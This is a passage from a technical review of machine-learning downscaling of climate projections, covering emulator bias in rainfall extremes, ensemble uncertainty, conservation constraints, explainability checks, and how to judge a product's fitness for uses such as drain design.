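Near the end of the century, internal variability accounted for more than half of the total variance in projected rainfall extremes, on average, compared with about 11% for the hottest day of the year and 27% for the hottest day of a decade. The share for rainfall is large partly because each 20-year period contains only two decades, so the "wettest day of a decade" is an average of two numbers.

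Pooling runs gives a much better basis for estimating rare events. In the supplement to a later version, Rampal and colleagues fitted extreme-value distributions to 2,000 annual maxima, taken from 50 years of all 40 runs of one global model. In a sample that size, a once-in-100-years amount should occur about 20 times, whereas a single 50-year run has a 39% chance of containing one. After downscaling, Rx1day increased by 6.0% per degree of warming, and the once-in-100-years amount by 9.6%. *Generative AI-Downscaling of Large Ensembles Project Unprecedented Future Droughts* (2025) applies the same approach to drought.

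### How errors in the tail carry over

More runs reduce the effect of chance but leave the emulator's own errors untouched. If the emulator's change has a bias b and single runs differ by a standard deviation σ, the typical error of the average is:

√(b² + σ²/N)

Suppose b is 5 percentage points and σ is 20. The error is then 20.6 points with one run and 5.9 with 40, but no number of runs can bring it below 5. Beyond 16 runs, the emulator's bias contributes more to the error than chance does. Most of the models in the New Zealand comparison had a bias of about 5 points for Rx1day.

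The type of error also affects the projected change. If heavy rainfall truly increases by 15%, from 100 to 115 mm, an emulator that makes all heavy rain 10% too light gives an increase from 90 to 103.5 mm, which is still 15%. An emulator that is right for today's climate but gives 108 mm for the future shows an increase of only 8%.

For Rx1day, the New Zealand estimates look fairly reliable, because ResGAN-v1's bias stayed between −1.5 and +1.9 points for all four global models not used in training. Those tests used perfect predictors, but the large ensemble used raw global fields without bias correction. According to the supplement, raw fields increased errors in the climate only slightly and hardly affected the projected change. This was probably helped by the fact that CCAM had been steered towards the global models' weather in the simulations used for this check. Other regional models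 may depart further from the global models that drive them, as ALADIN did in the Alpine tests.

Rarer events are harder to check. For the wettest day of a decade, the researchers had only three regional simulations to compare with, each with two values per period. The downscaled increase in the once-in-100-years amount was about 14% smaller per degree than the global model's. This could be a real local effect or an underestimate by the emulator, and only a larger set of regional simulations could show which. In their task-force paper, Rampal and colleagues say there is still too little information on how machine learning performs in extreme weather to form a general picture.

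The researchers generated one map per day because they found that extra maps barely changed the statistics. That check is weak because this design makes nearly the same map each time. The similarity may not matter much for the frequency of extremes over decades, since the network produces heavy rain about as often as CCAM does. But the ensemble can't show how differently a storm might have turned out under the same large-scale weather.

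### What a generative spread leaves out

Drawing many maps for one day samples only the local detail that the coarse fields don't determine. Other uncertainties need other experiments:

| Source of uncertainty | How to sample it |
|---|---|
| What the network learned from limited data | Several networks, trained separately |
| Regional weather that departs from the global model's | A generator trained on pairs of global and regional simulations |
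| Chance in the large-scale weather | Many runs of one global model |
| Choice of global model and emissions | Several of each |
| Choice of regional model | Emulators trained on different regional models |

González-Abad and Baño-Medina (2023), in *Deep ensembles to improve uncertainty quantification of statistical downscaling models*, tested the use of several networks under future conditions. They trained ten copies of DeepESD on 1980–2002 in a regional simulation of western North America, each from a different random start, and tested them up to 2100. Every copy m gives a mean temperature μₘ and a standard deviation σₘ. The combined variance is:

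σ² = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ

Suppose three networks predict 30, 32 and 34 °C, each with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The combined variance is the variance within each network (4) plus the variance between their predictions (2.67), or 6.67, so the 95% range widens from ±3.9 °C for one network to ±5.1 °C for the ensemble. The range grows when the networks disagree, as they may in weather unlike their training data.

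Compared with a single network, the ensemble raised the share of true values inside the 95% range on summer days by 4 percentage points in 2006–2040 and by 11 in 2071–2100. The typical error hardly changed in the first period and fell by about 0.1 °C in the last. Five or six networks gave most of the benefit, so the improvement takes little computing. However, networks with the same design and training data can share errors. If all of them underestimate summer warming, their agreement will make the result look more certain than it is.

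In *EnScale* (2025), which describes the one-pass generator of that name, most of the variation between samples comes from the step between the global model and the averaged regional fields. Adding fine detail contributes much less, although its share is larger for rainfall in the Alps. An emulator with perfect training learns only to add the detail, so when it receives raw global fields, its spread can leave out most of the uncertainty about what the regional model would have produced.

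The New Zealand ensemble also depends on a single regional model. Downscaling changed the global model's average response for extremes by 20% to 40% of its size, and another regional model might have changed it differently. Rampal and colleagues suggest comparing emulators trained on several regional models. Including the uncertainty from the choice of regional model would increase the total variance and could reduce the share due to chance.

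## Checking physical consistency and what the network relies on

Downscaled data can have realistic extremes and still be inconsistent with the global model, between variables or from one day to the next. The fine cells may average 11 mm of rain where the global model has 10 mm, a downpour may coincide with bright sunshine, or a heatwave may disappear for a day and return the next. These errors matter to a reservoir operator who needs accurate water totals, a fire service that needs to know where heat, dry air and wind coincide, and a health planner who needs hot days in the right sequence. Scores that treat each cell, variable and day separately can miss all of these faults.

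### Making the fine cells add up

Suppose a coarse cell has x = 10 mm of rain and a network predicts 4, 8, 12 and 20 mm for the four fine cells inside it. Their average is 11 mm, so the network has added water. The requirement is:

(1/n) Σ yᵢ = x

Harder, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling*, enforce this with an extra layer at the end of the network. One version multiplies every prediction ỹ by the same factor c. The average of the scaled values is c times the old average, so c must be x divided by that average:

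yⱼ = ỹⱼ · x / [(1/n) Σ ỹᵢ]

Here c is 10/11, and the four values become 3.6, 7.3, 10.9 and 18.2 mm, which average 10 mm. Another version subtracts the 1 mm surplus from every cell, giving 3, 7, 11 and 19 mm, but it would give a dry cell −1 mm. The softmax version replaces each ỹ with exp(ỹ) before scaling, so the result can't be negative.

The researchers tested these layers on maps of the total water in the air column. The softmax layer cut the root-mean-square error by 14% when the network doubled the resolution, but by only 3% when the network made the grid 16 times finer, probably because one coarse value then has to constrain 256 fine cells. Penalising the mismatch in the training loss worked less well. At fourfold refinement, it raised the error from 0.66 to 0.80 kg/m² and removed only part of the mismatch.

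A similar layer can enforce physical relationships between variables. Harder and colleagues had a network predict water vapour, liquid water and moist static energy, which combines the air's heat with the latent heat in its vapour. They then calculated temperature from these three. This cut the temperature error from 0.46 to 0.27 °C, but plain interpolation already achieved 0.28 °C, so the constraint mainly corrected the errors of a poor network.

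### When the coarse value is wrong

The water maps were an ideal case, because the researchers had made each coarse value by averaging the true fine ones. They also tested pairs of separate simulations, in which the coarse value differs from the average of the fine map:

| Data | Typical mismatch | Error without constraint | Error with softmax layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water content, fourfold refinement | 0 | 0.657 kg/m² | 0.582 kg/m² |
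| Temperature in New York State, 9 km to 3 km | 0.68 °C | 0.952 °C | 0.950 °C |
| Temperature in the global model NorESM, 2° to 1° | 2.48 °C | 2.35 °C | 2.89 °C |

The reason for the harm in the last row is simple. Within one coarse cell, let eᵢ be the error in fine cell i. Then:

average of eᵢ² = (average of eᵢ)² + variance of eᵢ

The constraint fixes the average error at the difference between the coarse value and the true average, whatever local detail the network adds. For NorESM, this difference alone is larger than the whole error of the unconstrained network, which could correct the coarse value.

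The same problem arises when an emulator takes raw fields from a global model. If the regional model would have produced 15 mm in the example cell, scaling the prediction down from 11 to 10 mm increases its error. If the global model is 20% too wet, the layer makes the fine map exactly 20% too wet. Conservation layers are therefore suitable when the user has good reason to trust the coarse value, and they should come after any bias adjustment.

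### Constraints in flow matching

Generative models can also fail to preserve the coarse average. *Physics-Constrained Adaptive Flow Matching for Climate Downscaling* (2026) adds penalties for rainfall and humidity to the training of a flow-matching model that increases the resolution of six variables tenfold. A penalty can pull the weights in the opposite direction from the main training goal, so the method adjusts the updates when the two conflict. This adjustment is meant to address the trade-off that weakened the penalty method in the water tests. The paper evaluates the model in Central Europe, where it was trained, and in Iberia and Northern Europe, which were withheld from training.

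A projection instead moves a generated map to the nearest one that meets the constraint exactly. If the constraint is a fixed average, the smallest change, measured by squared difference, is to shift every cell by the same amount, as the additive layer does. *Towards Physics-Constrained Rectified Flow for Climate Downscaling* (2026) examines what such projections can guarantee. Projecting onto a coarse average guarantees only that average. For example, four cells with 3, 7, 11 and 19 mm of rain meet a required average of 10 mm, even if the heaviest rain is on the wrong slope.

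### Scoring whole maps and several variables

Beucler and colleagues point out that calibrating each variable and location separately doesn't guarantee that they fit together. EnScale, the one-pass generator, addresses this with a training loss called the energy score:

loss = average of ‖Y − Ŷ‖ − ½ × average of ‖Ŷ − Ŷ′‖

Y is the true result, and Ŷ and Ŷ′ are two generated ones. The formula is CRPS with the distance between single values replaced by the distance between whole maps of temperature, rainfall, wind and solar radiation. *EnScale* first transforms each variable at each location to follow a standard normal distribution, so that the variable with the largest values doesn't dominate the distance.

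For the storm that drops 80 mm on one of two valleys, a generator that draws each valley's rainfall separately has a CRPS of 20 mm, the same as one that always puts the rain in exactly one valley. The energy score is 34 mm for the first generator and 28 mm for the second. Lower scores are better, so training on the energy score favours putting the rain in exactly one valley.

However, the score is more sensitive to some kinds of error than to others, and EnScale's ensembles were often miscalibrated for the highest value on the map.

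### Noise that repeats every day

*EnScale* compares its model with CorrDiff, which adds generated detail to a best estimate. The CorrDiff implementation drew one set of random noise for each ensemble member and reused it for every day. As a result, one member may put storm after storm in the same valley. The series looks smooth but varies too little.

The researchers therefore added a version of CorrDiff that draws new noise each day. Its energy score for temperature was 159, compared with 212 for the original CorrDiff and 171 for EnScale (lower is better). EnScale would have appeared 20% better than CorrDiff if they had tested only the original version, but it was 7% worse than the version with daily noise.

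The table gives errors in correlations for 2030–2039, averaged over locations. Errors for pairs of variables are absolute values. For consecutive days, a negative error means that the generated days are too weakly correlated.

| Method | Rain with wind | Temperature with rain | Rain on consecutive days | Wind on consecutive days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cell and variable drawn separately | 0.166 | 0.055 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
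| CorrDiff, same noise every day | 0.126 | 0.117 | +0.22 | +0.10 |
| CorrDiff, new noise every day | 0.026 | 0.024 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| EnScale | 0.043 | 0.035 | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| EnScale-t | 0.038 | 0.043 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

New noise greatly improved the links between variables but broke the links between days. EnScale-t, the temporal version, restores the links between days by using the previous day's generated map as an extra input. It first produces a coarse series, in which each day depends on the global model's current state and the day before, and then refines that series in stages. Using the previous day's map only at the coarse stage worked almost as well. The extra computing is small, with training taking 31 hours instead of 26.

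These links affect any statistic that spans several days. If daily values have variance σ² and consecutive days have correlation ρ, a two-day average has variance:

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If the true correlation between one day's wind and the next is 0.50 and a model gives 0.28, the standard deviation of its two-day averages will be about 8% too low, even when each day's wind has the right distribution. The error is larger for longer windy spells.

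The evidence for EnScale-t is strong on day-to-day correlation but weaker on physical consistency. The dependence tests covered variables in pairs rather than all four together, and *EnScale* leaves explicit physical checks to later work.

### Invented detail that looks real

In *Algorithmic Hallucinations of Near-Surface Winds*, Annau, Cannon and Monahan (2023) borrow the term "hallucinating" from image research to describe how a generative model invents local detail. They trained adversarial networks to turn 80 km reanalysis fields into 10 km winds like those simulated by the regional model WRF in three parts of North America. For comparison, they trained the same generator on absolute error alone, without a critic.

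On a day when Tropical Storm Leslie was forming over Florida, the adversarial network produced convincing small-scale winds, but in different places from WRF. Its output is acceptable for studying the statistics of many storms, but would mislead someone who read the map as a record of where the strongest gusts blew that day.

In the south-eastern region, adding the critic raised the typical wind error from 1.23 to 1.43 m/s. But it reduced the error in the variance of the eastward wind at a typical wavelength from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 1.03. In the mountainous West, that factor fell from 2.0 to 1.2. Terrain determines much of the local wind there, so the network without the critic had less detail to generate on its own.

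Even a perfect spectrum doesn't show that the details fit together. For wind, two process checks help:

divergence = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y

vorticity = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

The eastward wind is u and the northward wind is v. Divergence measures how fast air spreads out, and vorticity measures how fast it rotates. Suppose u increases by 2 m/s from west to east across a cell, while v decreases by 2 m/s from south to north, so the divergence is zero. If a network makes v increase by 2 m/s instead, each component still varies by a realistic amount, but there is a net outflow in both the east-west and north-south directions, and more air has to sink from above to replace it.

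Saccardi and colleagues found this kind of fault even in Central Europe, where their networks were trained. The spectra of u, v and kinetic energy were close to the truth, but those of divergence and vorticity were clearly wrong, even at large scales. Adding a spectral penalty to the training loss reduced these errors. CorrDiff's deterministic first step with this penalty reproduced the spectra better than the full CorrDiff model did. The penalty applies to u and v separately, so it restores sharp gradients without directly enforcing the relationship between the two. Divergence calculated from winds 10 m above steep ground is inexact, so the check works best as a comparison with the regional model's own winds.

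### Three networks that looked equally good

Explainability methods estimate which inputs a network's output depends on. Annau and colleagues shuffled one input at a time in a trained network and measured how the spectrum of the generated wind changed. Shuffling a measure of the energy available to thunderstorms had a clear effect in the Southeast and the central region, where they are common, but not in the West. This makes physical sense, though shuffling can understate the importance of inputs that carry overlapping information.

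*Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* applied explainability methods to three convolutional networks that downscale daily temperature over North America: a U-Net, DeepESD and a deeper network called CNN-PAN. All three were trained on reanalysis and observations for 1980–2008. In standard validation, the U-Net had the lowest daily error, but no network was best everywhere and the scores gave no reason to reject any of them.

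The researchers then gave all three networks the same high-emission projection from the global model EC-Earth. The U-Net projected warming close to the global model's. By 2071–2100, DeepESD and CNN-PAN had diverged from the global model in central and southern regions, in some cases by more than 2 °C. The differences were largest in August and on the hottest days, while results for the coldest days remained consistent with the global model.

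To find out why, the researchers made saliency maps with a method called integrated gradients. For each input i, it calculates:

Sᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

F is the network's prediction for one location, x is the day's input and x′ is a reference input. Sᵢ is the part of the change in the prediction that the method attributes to input i. The researchers ignored the sign, divided each map by its largest value and removed values below 0.1.

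Near-surface temperature was the most important input for all three networks. The U-Net relied mainly on nearby cells at every location. For a southern location, the other two drew on cells scattered across the whole area, and CNN-PAN's maps were noisy over much of the continent and parts of the ocean. These two networks end in layers that connect every output to the entire map, which makes distant connections easy to learn. Temperatures in the tropical south also vary little, so mistakes there add little to the training loss.

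### What a saliency map can prove

An invented example shows how a distant connection can stay hidden. L is the temperature aloft near a southern town, D is the temperature far to the north, and the two rise and fall together in the training data. Later, L and the town both warm by 3 °C, while D warms by 6 °C.

| Network | Scaled saliency of L | Scaled saliency of D | Predicted warming |
|---|---|---|---|
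| Prediction = L | 1 | 0 | 3.0 °C |
| Prediction = 0.6 L + 0.4 D | 1 | 0.67 | 4.2 °C |
| Prediction = L, but levelling off outside the training range | 1 | 0 | 1.5 °C |

All three networks make identical predictions in the training climate. The saliency map shows the fault in the second, whose error resembles the excess warming in the south of North America. It doesn't distinguish the first from the third, because both rely only on the local cell and dividing the map by its largest value removes how strongly they respond to it.

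Using nearby inputs therefore doesn't guarantee the right response. In the Spanish comparison, the U-Net fell well short of the global model's warming on the hottest days, while DeepESD did not. Using distant inputs isn't always a fault either, since a pressure pattern hundreds of kilometres away can determine the local wind direction. The North American study also used the global model's own warming as its reference, and that warming may be wrong locally.

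If a saliency map shows that a network relies on inputs that make no physical sense, that is good evidence for rejecting or redesigning it, but a physically sensible map is only weak evidence that the network can be trusted. When a map suggests that a local prediction depends implausibly on distant grid cells, a modeller can test the connection by warming only those cells in the input and checking whether the prediction changes. Checking whether the network predicts the right amount of warming requires a pseudo-reality test.

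## Deciding whether a downscaled product is fit for a given use

A downscaled dataset can be accurate enough to find the hottest districts of a city but not to size its storm drains. Users therefore have to judge a product against a particular decision, by working out which errors would change that decision and then looking for evidence about those errors.

### Substitutes for measuring the future

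| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated warmer climate kept out of training | Whether the model reproduces a known change | Errors in the simulation itself |
| Observed trends | Whether the product's past changes match measurements | Flaws that appear only with more warming |
| Independent regional models | Whether the result depends on one model's physics | Errors that the models share |
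| Selected cases rerun with a physics model | Errors in the storms that matter most | Errors in cases nobody selected |

An emulator's strongest test is against the future climate simulated by the physics model it copies. Gavin Schmidt links much of emulation's success to researchers being able to compare the emulator directly with that model and so decide how much confidence it deserves. That confidence applies only to how well the emulator reproduces the model.

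Observed trends are a useful test for temperature but a weak one for heavy rain. Suppose a region has warmed by 1 °C and its heaviest daily rain has increased by 7%. In the earlier example, chance alone made the change between two 20-year averages at one site uncertain by about 8%, so a product that gave an increase of only 2% could easily pass the test. Combining many sites helps only partly, because the same storms often affect nearby sites.

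Agreement between models is evidence of accuracy only if the models are independent. Two emulators trained on the same regional model can agree closely because both reproduce its errors.

Rerunning selected cases needs little computing. Simulating twenty storms for ten days each takes 200 simulated days, about 1.4% of the 40 years needed to cover two 20-year periods. The modeller should choose the storms from the coarse weather maps, because the emulator's wettest days would leave out any storm it missed. Twenty reruns can show whether the emulator makes such storms too weak, but not how often they will occur.

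### A drain designed for too little rain

Imagine a town in New Zealand that designs its drains for a once-in-20-years daily rainfall, which is 100 mm today. The engineer raises this figure by the projected change in Rx1day, the rainfall on the wettest day of the year, between 1981–2000 and 2041–2060. With the average changes for New Zealand in CORDEX-ML-Bench, the results are:

| Source of the projected change | Change | Design rainfall |
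|---|---|---|
| Regional simulation | +18% | 118 mm |
| Most models trained only on the past | +2% to +8% | 102–108 mm |
| The same range plus 5 points, the average gain from training on future years | +7% to +13% | 107–113 mm |

Suppose the town builds for 105 mm and the regional simulation turns out to be right. A future storm of 105 mm is then as rare as one of 105 / 1.18 = 89 mm today. If storms in this town become half as frequent with every extra 12 mm, the drains will overflow this many times as often as intended:

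2^((100 − 89)/12) ≈ 1.9

That is about once every ten or eleven years instead of once every 20.

An evaluator can expose the gap by calculating the change in Rx1day in a simulated future kept out of training, averaging it over the region, and comparing the result with the regional simulation's 18%. Neither daily RMSE nor a good Rx1day score for 1981–2000 would have revealed it. Even the error in the projected change at individual grid cells was little help, because Rampal and colleagues found similar values for high-ranked and low-ranked models.

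The engineer can also make a rough check without any new simulation, by working out how much Rx1day increases in the product per degree of warming. In the New Zealand simulation, the hottest day of the year warms by 2.26 °C, and Rx1day increases by about 8% per degree of that warming. Most models trained only on the past give 1% to 3.5% per degree, well below the roughly 7% per degree by which water vapour increases. Rates differ between regions, so a low figure doesn't prove there is an error, but it is a reason to ask the supplier questions.

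It helps to set the tolerance before seeing any results. If the engineer can accept an error of 5 mm, the product must give at least 113 mm. Most models trained only on the past fail, and models trained on future years are at best borderline. Until a product passes, the engineer could use the changes from several regional simulations directly.

A real design would also have to account for rarer storms, which may intensify more than Rx1day does, as they did in the large New Zealand ensemble, and for how a single town can differ from the regional average. Town drains also respond to bursts of rain lasting minutes or hours, which can intensify faster than daily totals. Rampal and colleagues wrote in their task-force paper that they knew of only one study showing that splitting daily maps into hourly ones can reproduce simulated changes in hourly extremes.

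### What the CORDEX task force has built and what it proposes

The CORDEX task force on machine learning wants common standards for learned downscaling. This was the position at the start of December 2026:

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Common benchmark | Exists for daily rainfall and maximum temperature in three regions, with open data and code |
| Tests with raw inputs and a second global model | Designed, with data available, but the main results are still to come |
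| Minimum training requirements | Planned |
| Acceptance criteria for each application | Planned |
| Shared pretrained models and training templates | Planned |
| Coordinated use of emulators and regional models | Proposed workflow, though individual groups already combine them |

The acceptance criteria matter most to a buyer, because the benchmark ranks models without setting a pass mark. An engineer can't tell from a model's third place out of 40 whether 108 mm is close enough to 118 mm. Rampal and colleagues want the criteria to define acceptable performance for each use and to set out how suppliers should quantify uncertainty and explain a product's limits. They also want guidelines to specify how much training data a model needs. The task force has become a longer-term Task Team, which is to take on this work.

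The proposed workflow keeps physics models central. Emulators would cover many more global models and help modellers choose which of the next generation to downscale with a regional model. This is a sensible use of an imperfect emulator, because a physics-based regional model then downscales the chosen global models. But if the emulator underestimates the change in the wettest global model, modellers might leave that model out.

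Climate scientists differ on how far this solves the problem. In *Experts*, a set of interviews for the news site Carbon Brief (Tandon, 2026), Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office sees emulating physics models as promising because future climates lie outside the observational record. William Collins of the University of East Anglia describes finding data to represent the future as the central challenge, which the field is still trying to overcome. Benestad, writing on the blog RealClimate, fears that institutions will replace traditional methods with learned ones to cut costs.

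McNeall's approach supplies an emulator with data on a warmer climate, but Collins's question then applies to the physics model that produced the data. The drainage engineer therefore needs to check both how well the emulator reproduces the 18% increase and whether other regional models give a similar figure.

### What climate services disclose

The largest planned public product is for the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service. ECMWF's *Downscaling of CMIP6 Climate Projections using Machine Learning Tools* (2025) invites bids for emulators to fill gaps in the CORDEX simulations. The aim is to cover all 14 CORDEX regions, which together include most of the world's land.

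The contractor must agree with ECMWF on minimum quantitative requirements for quality before training the model or producing data. The evaluation must cover accuracy and consistency in space and time, and the calibration of any uncertainty estimates. The documentation must explain the product's strengths and weaknesses relative to regional models, and the data files should identify the algorithm and the training data. These are good conditions, and the first is especially good because a contractor who sets the requirements after seeing the results can choose ones that the product already meets.

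ECMWF expected the contract to start in October 2025 and last at most 32 months, so it could run until mid-2028. Two members of the CORDEX task force acknowledge funding from it, so it is under way.

The call lists three gaps an emulator might fill: a missing emissions scenario, global model or region. It doesn't include new regional simulations, although it asks the contractor to identify any that would help. Emulators have worked best for new scenarios from a global model they were trained on, and have often been much less accurate for a new global model or region. Users of the finished dataset should therefore check which kind of gap each file fills.

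Existing services give useful guidance, but mostly on other kinds of product. ECMWF's catalogue entry for the Copernicus climate atlas lists observations, reanalyses, and global and regional projections, but no learned downscaling. The atlas's documentation, from the Spanish research council CSIC, records changes between versions and describes quality checks based on products such as maps and climate stripes. These checks can catch faulty data, but a plausible map could still show only half the correct increase in rainfall.

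Cal-Adapt, California's climate data service, explains how it selected its global models and recommends using as many of them as possible. *What is Downscaling?*, from NC CASC, an adaptation science centre for the north-central US, warns that a statistical product inherits biases in the observations it was trained on, such as too little snow. The Met Office's *AI4 Climate* describes British work, still at the research stage, on regional emulators, benchmark datasets and an open-access model.

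### CarbonPlan's data on stratospheric aerosol injection

In September 2026, CarbonPlan, a non-profit climate research organisation, released a statistically downscaled dataset that is an example of good disclosure and shows how much uncertainty can remain despite it. The dataset covers stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Zarakas, Chay and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection*. They downscaled output from two global models from a grid of about 1° to one of 0.25°. They used BCSD and a related method based on quantile delta mapping, QDMSD, neither of which uses a neural network.

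Anyone can inspect the data, code and documentation, and outside reviewers commented throughout the project. The team did not consider regional models because they need far more computing, but it acknowledges that these models have the advantage of not assuming that past relationships will persist. Reflective, which publishes a research roadmap for the field, also expects downscaling to be mainly statistical, though it says regional models may be important for some uses.

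Two methods and two global models give four versions of each scenario, so users can see where a difference comes from. These are invented changes in growing-season rainfall:

| | BCSD | QDMSD |
|---|---|---|
| Global model A | −6% | −3% |
| Global model B | +4% | +8% |

Changing the downscaling method shifts the result by 3 or 4 percentage points, while changing the global model shifts it by 10 or 11 and reverses its direction. A crop researcher with only one version of the data could not detect either effect.

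Two global models are still too few to show the full range of model results. *Uncertainty in Regional Monsoon Responses to Solar Radiation Modification* (Hirasawa, 2026) compared four models, six monsoon regions and three strategies for reflecting sunlight. In most cases, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of strategy, though South Asia was a notable exception. If model results followed a bell curve, two models would on average span only about 55% of the range that four would.

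Both downscaling methods also assume that relationships from past observations will still hold. No observed period combined high CO₂ with a thick layer of reflective particles, so both methods could be wrong in the same way and still agree. In earlier tests by Wang, Visioni and colleagues, some common methods did worse on such scenarios than on ordinary emission paths. A regional simulation of even one aerosol scenario would help check for a shared error.

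CarbonPlan's dataset is well suited to exploratory research, such as comparing crop yields with and without aerosol injection. It is too narrow a basis for designing a dam or claiming compensation. Users can easily find this out because the dataset is open.

### Questions to put to a supplier

University of Birmingham's *AI will not replace climate science* suggests a checklist for agencies that covers rare events, calibration at different levels of warming, comparison with physics models, and audits. Here is a fuller list for a buyer, with the questions most likely to rule out a product first:

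1. Which statistic, area and period did you test? Stop if yours is missing, for example if you need hourly rain and the supplier tested daily averages.
2. Which data and years did you train on? Stop if your planning period is warmer than the training climate and nobody has tested the model under that much warming.
3. In a simulated future kept out of training, what change did the model give for my statistic, and what was the correct change? Stop if the supplier has only present-day scores, or if the error exceeds the tolerance you set beforehand.
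4. Did you test with raw fields from the global models used in the product? Stop if the only tests used perfect predictors, meaning averages of the regional simulation itself.
5. How well did a simple method do in the same tests? Stop if it did equally well, and use the simple method.
6. What does the uncertainty range include? Stop if it covers only random local detail from one global model and your decision depends on the full range of possible climates.
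7. Do consecutive days and different variables fit together? Stop if you need heatwaves, droughts or fire weather and nobody has checked.
8. Can you rerun the most important cases with a regional model? Stop if the answer is no and the decision is expensive or hard to reverse.
9. Can an outside expert see the version history, training data and failed tests? Stop if the supplier shows only successes.

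For the drainage project, the third question alone would have ruled out most of the models trained only on past data. A supplier who can't answer a question may still be able to run the test that would answer it.

### Unequal access to data and computing

These questions are hardest to answer in regions with the fewest local projections. Rampal and colleagues report that some of the regions most vulnerable to climate change are underrepresented in coordinated regional modelling.

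A country with no regional simulations can't train its own emulator, and it can't rely on one trained for Europe, because emulators are usually less accurate in a new region. The country also lacks the simulations of future climate needed to answer the third question. The benchmark covers Southern Africa but doesn't yet include a tropical or monsoon region.

Open data remove part of the barrier. The whole benchmark is about 30 GB, small enough for a laptop, and CarbonPlan's tools let researchers extract only the part they need. The task force also wants to share pretrained models and develop networks that need less computing. Shared models would save training time but still need local tests. Funding a few regional simulations in these places would provide training data and a way to check the result.
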